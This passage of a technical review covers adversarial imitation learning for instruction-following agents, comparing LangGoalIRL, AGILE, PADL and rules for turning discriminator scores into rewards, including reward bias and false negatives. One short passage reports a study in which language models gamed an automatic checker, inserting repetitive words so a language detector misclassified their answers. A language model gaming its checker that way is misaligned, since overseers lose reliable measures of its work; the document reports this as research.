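There is no single right instruction for a route, as the purple wall and the television show. The generator is therefore variational, which means that it draws 128 random numbers $z$ before it starts writing, and different draws lead to different wordings. Its training on the expert's examples maximises

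$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \tau, c)}\big[\log p(c \mid z, \tau)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau, c)\,\|\,p(z \mid \tau)\big) .$$

The first term rewards the generator for reproducing the human's instruction $c$ for the trajectory $\tau$. During training, a helper network $q$ that has seen $c$ supplies $z$. The second term penalizes $z$ for differing from what the trajectory alone would suggest, which keeps $q$ from simply encoding $c$ in $z$. The penalty is needed because no human instruction is available in later use.

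The generated directions are serviceable. In buildings the generator had not seen, 79% of its words also occurred in the human instructions, but only 23% of its three-word sequences did. It can also miss a step, as when its directions for a route through a bedroom into a bathroom went straight from the hallway to the bathroom.

LangGoalIRL uses the generator in three ways:

- **Expert goal relabelling** writes two more instructions for every expert trajectory, which triples the expert data from 14,025 examples to about 42,000.
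- **Hindsight goal relabelling** gives the agent's own trajectories new instructions that describe what the agent actually did. The discriminator receives these pairs as positive examples, in half of its updates on average.
- **Hindsight goal sampling** adds the generated instructions to the list that the agent practises. Half of its attempts, on average, start from one of them.

For example, in one attempt the agent draws the instruction "leave the bedroom and wait by the stove", but turns the wrong way in the hallway and stops beside a couch. The generator then generates the instruction "walk down the hallway and stop at the couch" from this trajectory. The buffer stores the trajectory with both instructions.

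The discriminator now draws these steps as negatives with the stove instruction and as positives with the couch instruction. The photographs and movements are identical, so it cannot rely on how expert the walking looks and has to use the words. The policy trains on the same steps under the stove instruction, with the reward $g$ now gives them.

The couch instruction also joins the practice list. The agent may sample it later in the same building and produce another trajectory for the generator to describe. The loop thus starts from human-written instructions and keeps adding machine-generated ones.

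Relabelling changes what the discriminator learns. In AIRL the positive examples show expert behaviour, but after relabelling many of them show an unskilled agent wandering to a couch. A high score therefore means that the movements match the instruction, whether or not an expert made them. This is arguably closer to what a reward for instructions should measure, but the discriminator loses some of the preference for efficient routes that it would learn from expert examples.

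### Results in Room-to-Room

Room-to-Room is a dataset of 7,189 routes through 90 real buildings, including homes, offices, churches and hotels. A program generated the expert routes by computing the shortest path between two viewpoints, and people wrote only the instructions. The training set covers 61 buildings. Zhou and Small tested on 1,020 new instructions in those buildings and on 2,349 instructions in 11 buildings the agent had never entered. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal. Each method had 1 million interactions with the simulator, and the figures are averages of 8 runs.

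| Method | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| AGILE, reimplemented | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| LangGoalIRL without attention or generator | 35.9% | 21.6% |
| LangGoalIRL without generator | 44.9% | 30.8% |
| LangGoalIRL | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| LangGoalIRL after practice in the unseen buildings | – | 49.1% |

The row without attention is Zhou and Small's stand-in for the method that Fu, Korattikara and colleagues used in simulated houses, which joins the instruction's representation to the state's. Attention over the words improves on it by about nine points, but this only brings adversarial training level with cloning. The difference between 44.9% and 44.5% is well within the variation between runs, which is a little over one point. Without the generator, then, a learned reward and a million interactions gave almost no improvement over cloning.

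AGILE did worse than behavioral cloning. Zhou and Small attribute this to its binary reward, which is rarely nonzero. Unlike the original, their version trains with soft actor-critic and works on photographs, so the result is better evidence about AGILE's approach in this setting than about the system that Bahdanau and colleagues built.

The largest gain on unseen buildings came from training in them. Zhou and Small assumed that the agent could move around a new building but had no instructions or demonstrations for it. They used behavioural cloning to train a second policy that receives no instruction and moves as an expert typically would. This policy walked 15,000 routes through the new buildings, the generator described each one, and the agent trained for another million interactions with the resulting pairs as expert examples. Success rose from 35.7% to 49.1%.

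The choice of routes mattered a great deal. When the agent collected its 15,000 routes by moving at random without revisiting any viewpoint, it ended at 34.7%, no better than before the extra practice. With only 5,000 routes from the cloned policy, it reached 45.2%. Such practice could well be useful for a robot that will work in one building for years. But the 49.1% comes from an agent that had trained in the test buildings, so it is not comparable with results from agents that enter them for the first time.

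### When the discriminator recognises its own side's wording

Zhou and Small also tested LangGoalIRL with every combination of the generator's uses, but only in seen buildings. The middle columns of the table, which follow from the training algorithm, show where generated instructions appear in the discriminator's data.

| Uses of the generator | Among positives | Among negatives | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
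| None | no | no | 44.9% |
| Hindsight relabelling | yes | no | 42.7% |
| Hindsight sampling | no | yes | 39.9% |
| Expert relabelling | yes | yes | 45.0% |
| Expert relabelling and hindsight sampling | yes | yes | 44.4% |
| Expert and hindsight relabelling | yes | yes | 50.4% |
| Hindsight relabelling and hindsight sampling | yes | yes | 50.3% |
| All three | yes | yes | 53.0% |

Hindsight relabelling, the most important of the three uses, does harm when used alone. The agent then practises only human instructions, so generated ones never appear among the negatives. Zhou and Small observed that the discriminator learned to recognise generated instructions and gave them high rewards whatever the agent did. The formula for the ideal score also implies this. If an instruction never appears in the policy's data, $p_{\text{policy}}$ is zero for it, and every state paired with it in the expert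 data scores 1. The discriminator can therefore separate the expert data from the policy data perfectly without learning anything about following instructions.

The damage is small, about two points, because the policy trains only on human instructions and never collects the inflated rewards. Hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at something else, changes this by training the policy on its old steps paired with the generated instruction. Combining it with hindsight relabelling alone cut success to 10.1%, with wide variation between runs, because the policy was then learning from exactly those instructions for which the reward model rewarded everything.

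Including generated instructions in both the positive and negative examples fixes the problem. Under expert relabelling, the agent also practises the extra instructions, so its attempts at them become negatives, and success rises from 42.7% to 50.4%. Hindsight sampling reaches 50.3%. The close agreement between these two separate ways of supplying the missing negatives is good evidence for Zhou and Small's diagnosis.

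The 39.9% for hindsight sampling alone looks like the same shortcut in reverse. Generated instructions then occur only among the negatives, so a discriminator could learn to score them low whatever the agent does. Zhou and Small attribute the result to poor generalisation, which is compatible with this explanation. Including generated instructions among both positives and negatives is not enough, since expert relabelling with hindsight sampling does so and still performs no better than using no generator. The gain seems to require positives that pair the agent's own trajectories with descriptions that fit them.

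Adding synthetic instructions to a discriminator's data carries this risk, and language models now make such instructions easy to produce. Kondoh and colleagues avoid it in the adversarial half of CounterAlign by using the same instructions and camera images for the expert's and the policy's examples.

### Room-to-Room since LangGoalIRL

Navigators have since far exceeded these figures without learned discriminators. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reached 86% on the unseen validation buildings and 85% on the separate test buildings, where people reached 86%. Later systems on the same benchmark have mostly scored lower. On the unseen validation buildings, *VISTA* (2025) reached 77.8% and *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) reached 78%.

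A harder version of the benchmark makes the agent move through continuous space instead of jumping between fixed viewpoints. *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reached 81.5% on this version in unseen buildings by using a general language model, GPT-6 Astra, to direct a smaller network that moves the agent. On a related benchmark with longer instructions, the system matched human followers at about 90%.

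Wang and colleagues' method closely resembles the goal generator. They too trained one model to write instructions for routes and another to follow them, and used each to improve the other. But they also had the navigator try to follow every generated instruction, and accepted an instruction only if the navigator closely retraced the original route. They rewrote the rest. LangGoalIRL has no such filter, so a description that leaves out the bedroom is still used as a positive example. After three rounds, Wang and colleagues had about 20 million instructions, which they used to train their navigator with supervised learning.

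The comparison with LangGoalIRL is unfair because these systems may use information that Zhou and Small ruled out. The walking network in NavGPT-3 learned from about 19 million examples, some of which give the direction of the shortest path from places where an earlier policy had strayed. *SimpleVLN* (2026) describes a navigator trained first by imitation, then with DAgger, in which an expert labels the right action in states the policy has reached, and finally by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. A simulator that stores the goal's position can compute that reward with a line of code. Zhou and Small assumed that neither the right actions nor the goal's position was available.

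They did include one system with such information, a 2019 navigator by Tan, Yu and Bansal, as a rough upper bound. They list it at 64.5% on unseen buildings, while Wang and colleagues list it at 52%. The higher figure probably comes from a version that first explored the test buildings. If so, it should be compared with LangGoalIRL's 49.1% rather than its 35.7%.

So Room-to-Room is no longer a good argument for learning a reward. The argument for LangGoalIRL depends on settings where nobody can supply the right action or check the result automatically, and a benchmark with known goal positions can only simulate such settings.

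### Simulated characters and robots

Computer animation is a better case, since "swing the sword like this" has no obvious programmed reward. In *PADL*, Juravsky, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid with a sword and shield to perform skills on command. They used 131 motion clips, about nine minutes in all, with 265 written captions.

PADL first learns a shared embedding space in which a motion clip and its caption are close together. It then trains a discriminator $D(s,s',z)$ to score a single transition from one pose to the next, given a point $z$ in that space. During this training, $z$ comes from the clip, so captions are never an input to the discriminator. After training, $z$ comes from a user's command instead.

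The discriminator has two kinds of negatives: the character's own movements and real movements from other clips. The real ones train it to reject lifelike motion that doesn't match $z$, such as a perfect sword swing when $z$ represents a walk. Without them, any lifelike motion might earn a good score. Mismatched instructions in CounterAlign and relabelled trajectories in LangGoalIRL create the same pressure to follow the command.

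The trained character strolled correctly when told to "take a leisurely stroll", although no caption contained the word "leisurely". It performed a right slash when told "right slash" but slashed left when told "right slash with sword". Juravsky and colleagues attribute such errors to the small number of captions. This fits the design, because the adversarial part can only teach the skill that $z$ represents, and the language encoder picked the wrong $z$. When a task also required the character to reach a place or knock something over, programmed rewards covered that part.

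Later work on language-directed characters has mostly moved away from a discriminator as the main source of reward:

- *SuperPADL* (2024), the direct successor, scales up by progressive supervised distillation, in which a policy learns to copy others that have already mastered the skills.
- *LangWBC* (2025) controls a real humanoid with a student policy that copies a teacher's actions.
- *SCRIPT* (2026) trains a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise, to imitate expert data. It then improves the policy by reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching the text and for physical plausibility.
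- *ADAPT* (2026) also uses a diffusion policy and runs it on a real humanoid in real time, while the user changes the command.
- *LYRIC* (2026) extends text control to handling objects with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

Discriminators are still used where the set of commands is small or the policy already understands language. *SkillX* (2026), on humanoid football, uses a separate discriminator for each skill because a single shared one gave ambiguous rewards. Its commands are skill labels, not sentences, and one network per skill would not work for free text. *TAD* (2026) uses a discriminator to train a smaller vision-language-action policy from a teacher's trajectories, with no reward from the environment. In TAD and CounterAlign, the policy can already follow instructions before adversarial training, whereas LangGoalIRL's had to learn most of its language from 14,025 sentences.

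## Turning the discriminator's score into a reward

GAIL, AIRL and AGILE each train a discriminator but use different rules to compute the policy's reward from its score $D$. The table compares these rules, and $\log D$, at three values of $D$.

| Rule | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded reward (AGILE) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ (GAIL) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
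| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ (AIRL) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Under all of these rules, raising the discriminator's score never lowers the reward, so they differ only in how far apart they space the rewards and in the rewards' sign. $\log D$ separates low-scoring states more than high-scoring ones. Raising $D$ from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.61 to the reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.59. These two gains are reversed for $-\log(1-D)$ and equal for AIRL's log-odds.

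Each of the three logarithmic rules amounts to minimizing a different measure of distance between the expert's occupancy measure and the policy's. A perfect match is optimal under all three, so there is no theoretical reason to prefer one. But this holds only if all episodes have the same length, and much of the trouble with these rules comes from tasks where episode lengths vary.

### What the threshold does

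Thresholding the score at 0.5 discards the discriminator's confidence. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both give a reward of 1, while 0.49 and 0.01 both give 0, so a tiny change in the network can switch a state's reward on or off when its score is near 0.5.

There is a decent case for ignoring the discriminator's confidence in AGILE. Its filter against false negatives (successful attempts that would otherwise count as failures) removes most finished states from the negative examples, so the scores of finished states can drift towards 1. Under $-\log(1-D)$, a finished state would then earn 4.6 at a score of 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, although the task is equally complete in both cases. The thresholded reward is 1 in both. It also bounds the return, which is at most 26.0 for a 30-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$.

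Because the agent receives a reward at every step, it gets a higher return if it keeps the finished arrangement in place. An agent that finishes on step 10 of 30 and leaves the blocks alone collects 17.4, while one that moves a block away on step 11 and never repairs the damage collects 0.91. But a high return does not guarantee success, because AGILE's tests are based on the last state. An agent that holds the arrangement through step 29 and breaks it on step 30 fails, even though it collects 16.6.

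The threshold also means the reward doesn't rise steadily as the policy gets closer to the goal, but a graded reward might not help AGILE much, because an ideal discriminator whose expert examples are all finished states would score ordinary unfinished states 0 anyway. GAIL and AIRL can reward progress because their expert data include the states along the way.

In AGILE, any early guidance has to come from the discriminator's mistakes. Bahdanau and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 20–50% during the first 20 million training steps. They suspect that these undeserved rewards worked as a curriculum that started easy and became stricter. AGILE's policy learned the spatial-relations task faster than the same algorithm did with only the programmed reward, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

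Bahdanau and colleagues withdrew their argument for the threshold after realising they had compared it with $\log D$ instead of GAIL's actual rule, $-\log(1-D)$. They never ran AGILE with GAIL's rule, though they expect it would work. So AGILE succeeded with the threshold, but there is no evidence that the threshold works better than GAIL's rule.

### Reward bias

Every episode of the spatial-relations task lasts 30 steps, so adding a constant to all the rewards would not change which policy is best. In many other tasks, the agent can affect the episode's length. A walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and a reaching task may end when the gripper touches the block. In these tasks, the agent gains by prolonging the episode if every step earns a positive reward, and by ending it early if every step earns a negative one. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) call this reward bias in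 *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

Their example has three states: a start, a middle and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from start to middle to goal. Another agent takes a detour, going from the middle back to the start once before it finishes. An ideal discriminator that compares the two gives the move from start to middle a score of 0.5, the move from middle to goal 2/3, and the backward move 0. Under $-\log(1-D)$ the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns

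$$0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 = 1.78 ,$$

and the detour earns

$$0.69 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.69 + 0.97 \times 1.10 = 2.44 .$$

The backward move carries no penalty and lets the agent collect the first reward twice. (Kostrikov and colleagues use base-10 logarithms for the rewards, which changes the scale but not the ranking.) The problem persists after the policy matches the expert. Both of the expert's moves then score 0.5, so the direct route earns 1.38 and the detour 2.05, and further training pushes the policy away from the behaviour it has just learned.

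$\log D$ fails on the opposite kind of task, where the agent should keep going. Suppose a walking robot imitates its expert perfectly, so every step scores 0.5 and gets a reward of −0.69. Walking for 1,000 steps gives a discounted total of −69, while falling over after ten steps gives −6.6. AIRL's log-odds reward can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes a clumsy agent from an expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

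They also measured how well an agent can perform from the bias alone. They fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5, which gave every step a reward of 0.69 whatever the agent did. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent reached about a third of the expert's return and outperformed behavioural cloning, even though it had seen no demonstrations. A good GAIL result on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

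Their other tests used a simulated robot arm that had to finish each task quickly. In one task, the arm reached for one of three blocks, and an input to the policy marked which one, serving as a very simple instruction. In the other, it pushed one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward and the usual treatment of episode endings, the agent failed completely.

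The usual treatment assigns zero reward to everything after the end of an episode. Kostrikov and colleagues learned that value instead. When an episode ends, the agent enters an artificial absorbing state $s_a$ and stays there forever. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator scores it like any other. The return from the last real step becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r(s_a) .$$

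At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 99, so even a small learned reward for having finished has a large effect. In the three-state example, both routes now earn rewards indefinitely, but the detour earns less because its backward move gets no reward. Kostrikov and colleagues had the value network learn this sum step by step because using the formula directly was much less stable. Their agent then learned quickly from the human demonstrations.

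Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested the same issue in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents on ten control tasks. In five of the tasks, episode length varied and longer episodes went with better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rules on these five tasks. Adding an absorbing state removed the advantage, which strongly supports Kostrikov and colleagues' account.

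Once the bias was removed, AIRL's log-odds reward worked best with demonstrations from a trained agent, and $-\log(1-D)$ worked best with demonstrations from people. The second result is probably more relevant to instructions, where people would supply the examples, although none of the ten tasks involved language.

Some later work adjusts the reward itself. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) trains simulated drivers with the AIRL reward, which is negative on average because the discriminator is usually right. Earlier work had added a constant of 5 to encourage survival. The newer method adjusts the offset during training to hold the average reward at a chosen target, because otherwise the incentive to survive would shrink whenever the discriminator improved. A survival incentive suits driving, where longer episodes are usually better,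 but it would be a poor choice for "reach the block". *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) proposes a new reward function for tasks that can end in several ways, where the existing rules are likely to fail.

A fixed bias toward longer or shorter episodes is harder to defend when the policy follows instructions, because the same policy might be told both to "stop at the couch" and to "keep circling the table". A learned reward for the absorbing state could in principle depend on the instruction, so that stopping early earns a high reward for the first and a low one for the second. Of these experiments, the one in which the arm chooses among three blocks comes closest to testing this.

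### A rule found by search

People designed all the rules so far, but Chirra and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to search for a better one. Each rule is a short program that takes the discriminator's log-odds $x = \log D - \log(1-D)$ and returns a reward. The search started with the three logarithmic rules and a fourth, $-x e^{x}$, from a method called FAIRL.

Each generation of the search went as follows:

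1. Draw 20 pairs of rules at random from the current set.
2. Give the language model the code and results for each pair, and prompt it to write a new rule that improves on both.
3. Train agents with each new rule on a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders.
4. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the agents' behaviour and the expert's, roughly how much one set of states and actions would have to shift to become the other.
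5. Keep the ten rules with the smallest distance.

Ten generations produced 200 candidates in about three hours. The best was

$$r(x) = 0.5 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x) \cdot [\tanh(x) + 1] .$$

Since $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ is $D$, this simplifies to $D^3 / (D^2 + (1-D)^2)$, which gives 0.001, 0.25 and 0.89 at scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Like AGILE's threshold, this reward stays between 0 and 1 and is close to zero for poor states, but it rises smoothly through the middle.

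Chirra and colleagues call the method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL). *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same acronym for Distributional Aligned Learning, an unrelated method that trains instruction-following agents from recorded data.

On Space Invaders, the discovered rule cut the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the return by 12.5% compared with GAIL's rule, the best rule in the starting set. Tasks that played no part in the search are a more useful test. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert, the discovered rule scored 0.66 against GAIL's 0.52 on the game Asterix, and 1.01 against 0.85 on Breakout. On five simulated robots, it had the best mean score, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. It also beat GAIL's rule on Space Invaders under a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

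Chirra and colleagues repeated the three games with four ways of regularising the discriminator and with none. The discovered rule beat GAIL's in only three of these five comparisons. With no regularisation, GAIL's rule led by 0.85 to 0.80.

Chirra and colleagues attribute the stability to the discovered rule giving almost no reward for near-random behaviour, which they argue adds noise to the policy's training. During training, most of the agent's log-odds fell between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that they associate with near-random behaviour. The discovered rule gives almost nothing below −1.8, so it filters out that behaviour while still separating mediocre states from good ones. GAIL's rule gives 0.13 at −2, which is 18% of what it gives at 0, compared with under 1% for the discovered rule. Policies trained with the discovered rule settled into more decisive choices, much like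 an agent trained on the game's real rewards.

An ablation on Space Invaders supports this. $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ alone, which has the flattest tail, did worst, $0.5[\tanh(x)+1]$ alone did better, and their product did best. All three stay between 0 and 1, so bounding the reward can't fully explain the differences, although Chirra and colleagues suspect it also helps. Bounded rewards are common in practice. For example, *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a graded adversarial reward for robot locomotion that also stays between 0 and 1.

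A second search on Space Invaders found rules of a similar shape, and one on Breakout found the same rule again among its top five, so the result doesn't look like a fluke of one run. But the rule is always positive, so it has the bias Kostrikov and colleagues described. In their three-state example, once the policy matches the expert, the detour still earns 48% more reward than the direct route. Chirra and colleagues' tests would not reveal this bias, because their robot episodes have a fixed length and longer episodes are generally better in their games. The rule also doesn't correspond to any of the standard distance measures, so nothing guarantees that a policy trained with it will match the expert.

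### Was AGILE's binary reward to blame in Room-to-Room?

Zhou and Small suggested that binary, sparse rewards held AGILE back in Room-to-Room but did not test this. A comparison in Chirra and colleagues' appendix comes close to testing it. One of the reward rules there gives +0.5 when the discriminator's score is above 0.5 and −0.5 when it is below. This is AGILE's thresholded reward minus 0.5, and the subtraction makes no difference when every episode has the same length, as on the five robots.

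| Task | Binary rule | Discovered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| Hopper | 1.59 | 1.65 |
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Walker2d | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Asterix (game) | −0.01 | 0.66 |
| Breakout (game) | −0.01 | 1.01 |

Agents trained with the binary rule learned nothing on HalfCheetah and little on Ant, but they were competitive on the other three robots and better on Reacher. The two games are less informative because their episodes vary in length, so the rule's negative rewards encourage the agent to lose quickly. Two graded rules that can also go negative did equally badly on them. A binary reward can therefore severely impair adversarial training on some tasks without harming it on others, which makes Zhou and Small's suggestion plausible for Room-to-Room but doesn't confirm it.

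Their own results are mixed. In familiar buildings, AGILE was well behind the simplest adversarial method with a graded reward, the version of LangGoalIRL without attention or a generator. In new buildings, AGILE was ahead, 25.3% to 21.6%. If sparse rewards were AGILE's main handicap, it is hard to see why the handicap would disappear in new buildings.

Too much else differed between AGILE and the graded methods to isolate the reward:

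- **Expert data.** AGILE's discriminator learned from the final state of each expert trajectory, while the others learned from every step. That left it 14,025 human-labelled positives, when its best results in the much simpler grid took about 130,000.
- **Inputs.** AGILE's discriminator scored states alone. The others also received the action and the next state.
- **Training time.** Every method had 1 million interactions. The original AGILE trained for 500 million steps.
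- **False negatives.** Zhou and Small's description of their AGILE baseline doesn't mention the filter that the original needed.
- **Stopping.** An agent in Room-to-Room decides when to stop, which the grid agent could not do. A reward that is never negative gives it a reason to linger among accepted viewpoints, and this would lower the success rate even if the reward were not sparse.

A clean test would keep the discriminator, dataset and policy algorithm fixed and change only the rule that turns the score into a reward. Running the AGILE baseline with $-\log(1-D)$ would do this. Hindsight experience replay, a standard remedy for sparse rewards, would have been another check. Zhou and Small applied it only to their own system, where it raised success in familiar buildings from 44.9% to 46.4%. They attributed the small gain to AIRL's rewards not being sparse. If that is right, the gain on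 AGILE should be larger.

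## Successful attempts labelled as failures

Every rule for turning the discriminator's score into a reward relies on successful attempts scoring highly, but standard training labels all of the agent's attempts as negative examples. This does little harm early on, because a new policy almost never succeeds. As the policy improves, it carries out the instruction more often, and the discriminator is still trained to give these successes, called false negatives, low scores.

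Żołna and colleagues consider the extreme case of a perfect agent, whose attempts look just like the expert's. The discriminator can then lower its loss only by memorising accidental details of the expert's recordings, so successful attempts could earn as little reward as failed ones.

### A worked example

Suppose an instruction has 100 goal states and the expert's examples cover them evenly, so each makes up 1% of the examples. The agent has become fairly good. It spends 60% of its steps in goal states, but always in the same ten, because those are the quickest to reach. Each of the ten makes up 6% of the agent's states, and an ideal discriminator gives it a score of

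$$D^* = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.06} \approx 0.14 .$$

The thresholded reward is 0 for any score up to 0.5, so the agent now gets no reward in the states where it succeeds, just as when it fails. GAIL's rule, $-\log(1-D)$, gives a slightly higher reward for success (0.15) than for failure (0).

The other 90 goal states, which the agent never visits, score 1. A goal state passes the threshold only while the agent visits it less often than it appears in the expert's examples. If the agent spread the same 60% evenly over all 100 goal states, each would score $0.01/0.016 \approx 0.63$ and keep its reward. An agent that favours particular solutions therefore loses its reward much sooner, and discounting encourages this because it makes quick solutions worth more.

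If the aim is imitation, as in GAIL, the low scores are correct. They push the agent from the ten goal states it favours towards the other 90 until it covers the expert's whole range. But any one goal state satisfies an instruction such as "put a red circle above a blue square". An agent that always builds this arrangement in the nearest free spot has followed the instruction, yet adversarial training takes away its reward.

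A fixed checker that wrongly rejects correct answers seems to do less damage than a discriminator that does the same. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models learned from an automatic checker that rejected every answer written in English, including the correct ones. Almost nothing earned a reward at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. The error delayed training but did not make it collapse. A discriminator blocks such workarounds because it keeps training on the agent's latest attempts, so each new kind of success also ends up among the negatives.

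### AGILE's filter

AGILE's filter keeps only the lowest-scoring fraction $\rho$ of the agent's states as negatives, where $\rho$ is the anticipated negative rate. In the example, the ten favourite goal states score 0.14 and the unfinished states score 0, so the filter removes successes first. With $\rho = 50\%$, it removes 50 of every 100 states, all of them successes, and leaves ten successes and 40 failures. Each of the ten goal states then makes up 2% of the negatives, so its score rises only to $0.01/0.03 \approx 0.33$, which is still too low to earn a reward. With $\rho = 25\%$, only failures remain as negatives, so the goal states score 1.

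In this example, no successes get through the filter if $\rho$ is below 40%, the agent's actual share of failures. Choosing $\rho$ therefore means guessing how often the agent will fail, and the safe value falls as the agent improves. An agent in GridLU-Relations that finishes on the tenth of 30 steps and then leaves the blocks alone spends 70% of its time in goal states, so a $\rho$ of 25% is low enough. If it always finished on the sixth step, 83% of its states would be goal states, and a third of the negatives that survived the filter would be successes. Old failures in the replay buffer leave some margin.

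Bahdanau and colleagues' results fit this prediction. With $\rho$ above 25%, the agent learned faster at first, but its success rate began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. With $\rho$ at 25%, the success rate stayed stable for all 500 million steps. The reward model's accuracy followed the same pattern. In preliminary experiments, using all of the agent's states as negatives clearly hindered the reward model.

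The worked example predicts that the reward model will start withholding rewards from finished states, but Bahdanau and colleagues compared its outputs with the programmed reward during training and found that this kind of error stayed below 3%. (They call these errors false negatives too, but they mean the reward model's mistakes, not mislabelled training examples.) When $\rho$ was too large, the model instead gave more rewards for states that did not satisfy the instruction. They don't explain this. One possibility is that a real network, unlike an ideal one, can't score ten particular goal states differently from the other 90. If it keeps receiving similar finished states under both labels, it may become worse at telling finished from unfinished. The curves are good evidence that false negatives do damage, but weaker evidence about how.

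Small values of $\rho$ can also discard useful training examples. Early in training almost all of the agent's states are failures, and a $\rho$ of 25% removes the three quarters that the discriminator scores highest. Those include near misses, such as a red circle diagonally above the blue square, which could teach the discriminator the most. This probably explains why the agent learns faster at first with larger values. The filter also relies on the discriminator's own scores, so if the discriminator wrongly gives the diagonal arrangement a high score, the filter removes the examples that would have corrected the mistake.

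Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning $\rho$ for each task. This requires measuring how often the agent succeeds, which was easy in GridLU-Relations because a programmed reward existed. Without one, people would have to judge episodes for every value of $\rho$ they tried.

Anyone who tunes $\rho$ should also correct the error in the published pseudocode that makes the number of negatives depend on $\rho$. The pseudocode leaves the intended 128 negatives at 50%, but 384 at 75%. Without the correction, comparing values of $\rho$ would also change the balance between the two classes, which by itself shifts every score.

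Żołna and colleagues mention Actor Early Stopping, another heuristic from earlier work, which ends an episode once the discriminator's predictions suggest that the agent is doing well. As a result, fewer successful states reach the negative data. Like AGILE's filter, this heuristic depends on a discriminator that is already fairly good.

### Treating the agent's attempts as unlabelled

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) treats the expert's demonstrations as examples of success and the agent's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. It trains the discriminator with positive-unlabelled learning, a set of methods for training a classifier from this kind of data. The discriminator learns to separate success from failure instead of expert from agent.

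Write $\eta$ for the share of successes in the agent's data, known as the positive class prior. If the discriminator treats all of these data as negatives, its average loss on them has two parts, $\eta$ times the loss on the successes plus $1-\eta$ times the loss on the failures. Only the loss on the failures belongs in the objective. Nobody knows which attempts succeeded, but if the successes resemble the expert's examples, the expert's examples can stand in for them:

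$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}\big[-\log(1-D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\log(1-D)\big] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[-\log(1-D)\big] .$$

Suppose 60% of the agent's states are successes, and the discriminator correctly scores every success at 0.9 and every failure at 0.1. Treating all the agent's states as negatives gives a loss of $0.6 \times 2.30 + 0.4 \times 0.11 = 1.42$, 97% of which comes from successes that the discriminator scored correctly. Subtracting the successes' part of the loss, $0.6 \times 2.30$, which is estimated from the expert's examples, leaves 0.04, the same as if someone had labelled every attempt by hand.

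With a large network, this estimate can go badly wrong. A loss on failures cannot be negative, but the difference on the right-hand side can. If the network memorises the demonstrations and scores them at 0.999, their term grows to $0.6 \times 6.91 = 4.14$. The difference falls to −2.72, and the loss keeps improving although the discriminator has learned nothing more about the task. Xu and Denil therefore adopted a correction that Kiryo and colleagues had published in 2017, which puts a floor under the difference:

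$$L_D = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[-\log D\big] + \max\Big(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\log(1-D)\big] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[-\log(1-D)\big]\Big) .$$

The slack $\beta$ allows for noise in small batches, and Xu and Denil set it to zero in all of their imitation experiments. When the difference falls below the floor, the training algorithm takes a step that raises it. The formula here follows the paper's general risk estimator. The version the paper writes out with logarithms swaps the agent's data and the expert's inside the maximum, so it is a poor basis for a reimplementation. The policy's reward is still GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$.

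With this change, the ideal score is $\eta\, p_{\text{expert}}/p_{\text{policy}}$, capped at 1. If the agent's successes have the same distribution as the expert's examples, this score is the probability that the state is a success, unlike an ordinary discriminator's score.

With positive-unlabelled learning, an agent that spread its successful 60% evenly over the 100 goal states would ideally score $0.6 \times 0.01/0.006 = 1$ in each, compared with 0.63 from an ordinary discriminator. The agent that favours ten goal states would ideally score only $0.6 \times 0.01/0.06 = 0.1$ in those states, which is lower than the 0.14 it gets from an ordinary discriminator. In theory, positive-unlabelled learning does not correct the low scores of an agent whose successes are narrower than the expert's. In practice, the result depends on whether the network generalises across goal states and gives the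 ten favourites similar scores to the rest.

### The class prior

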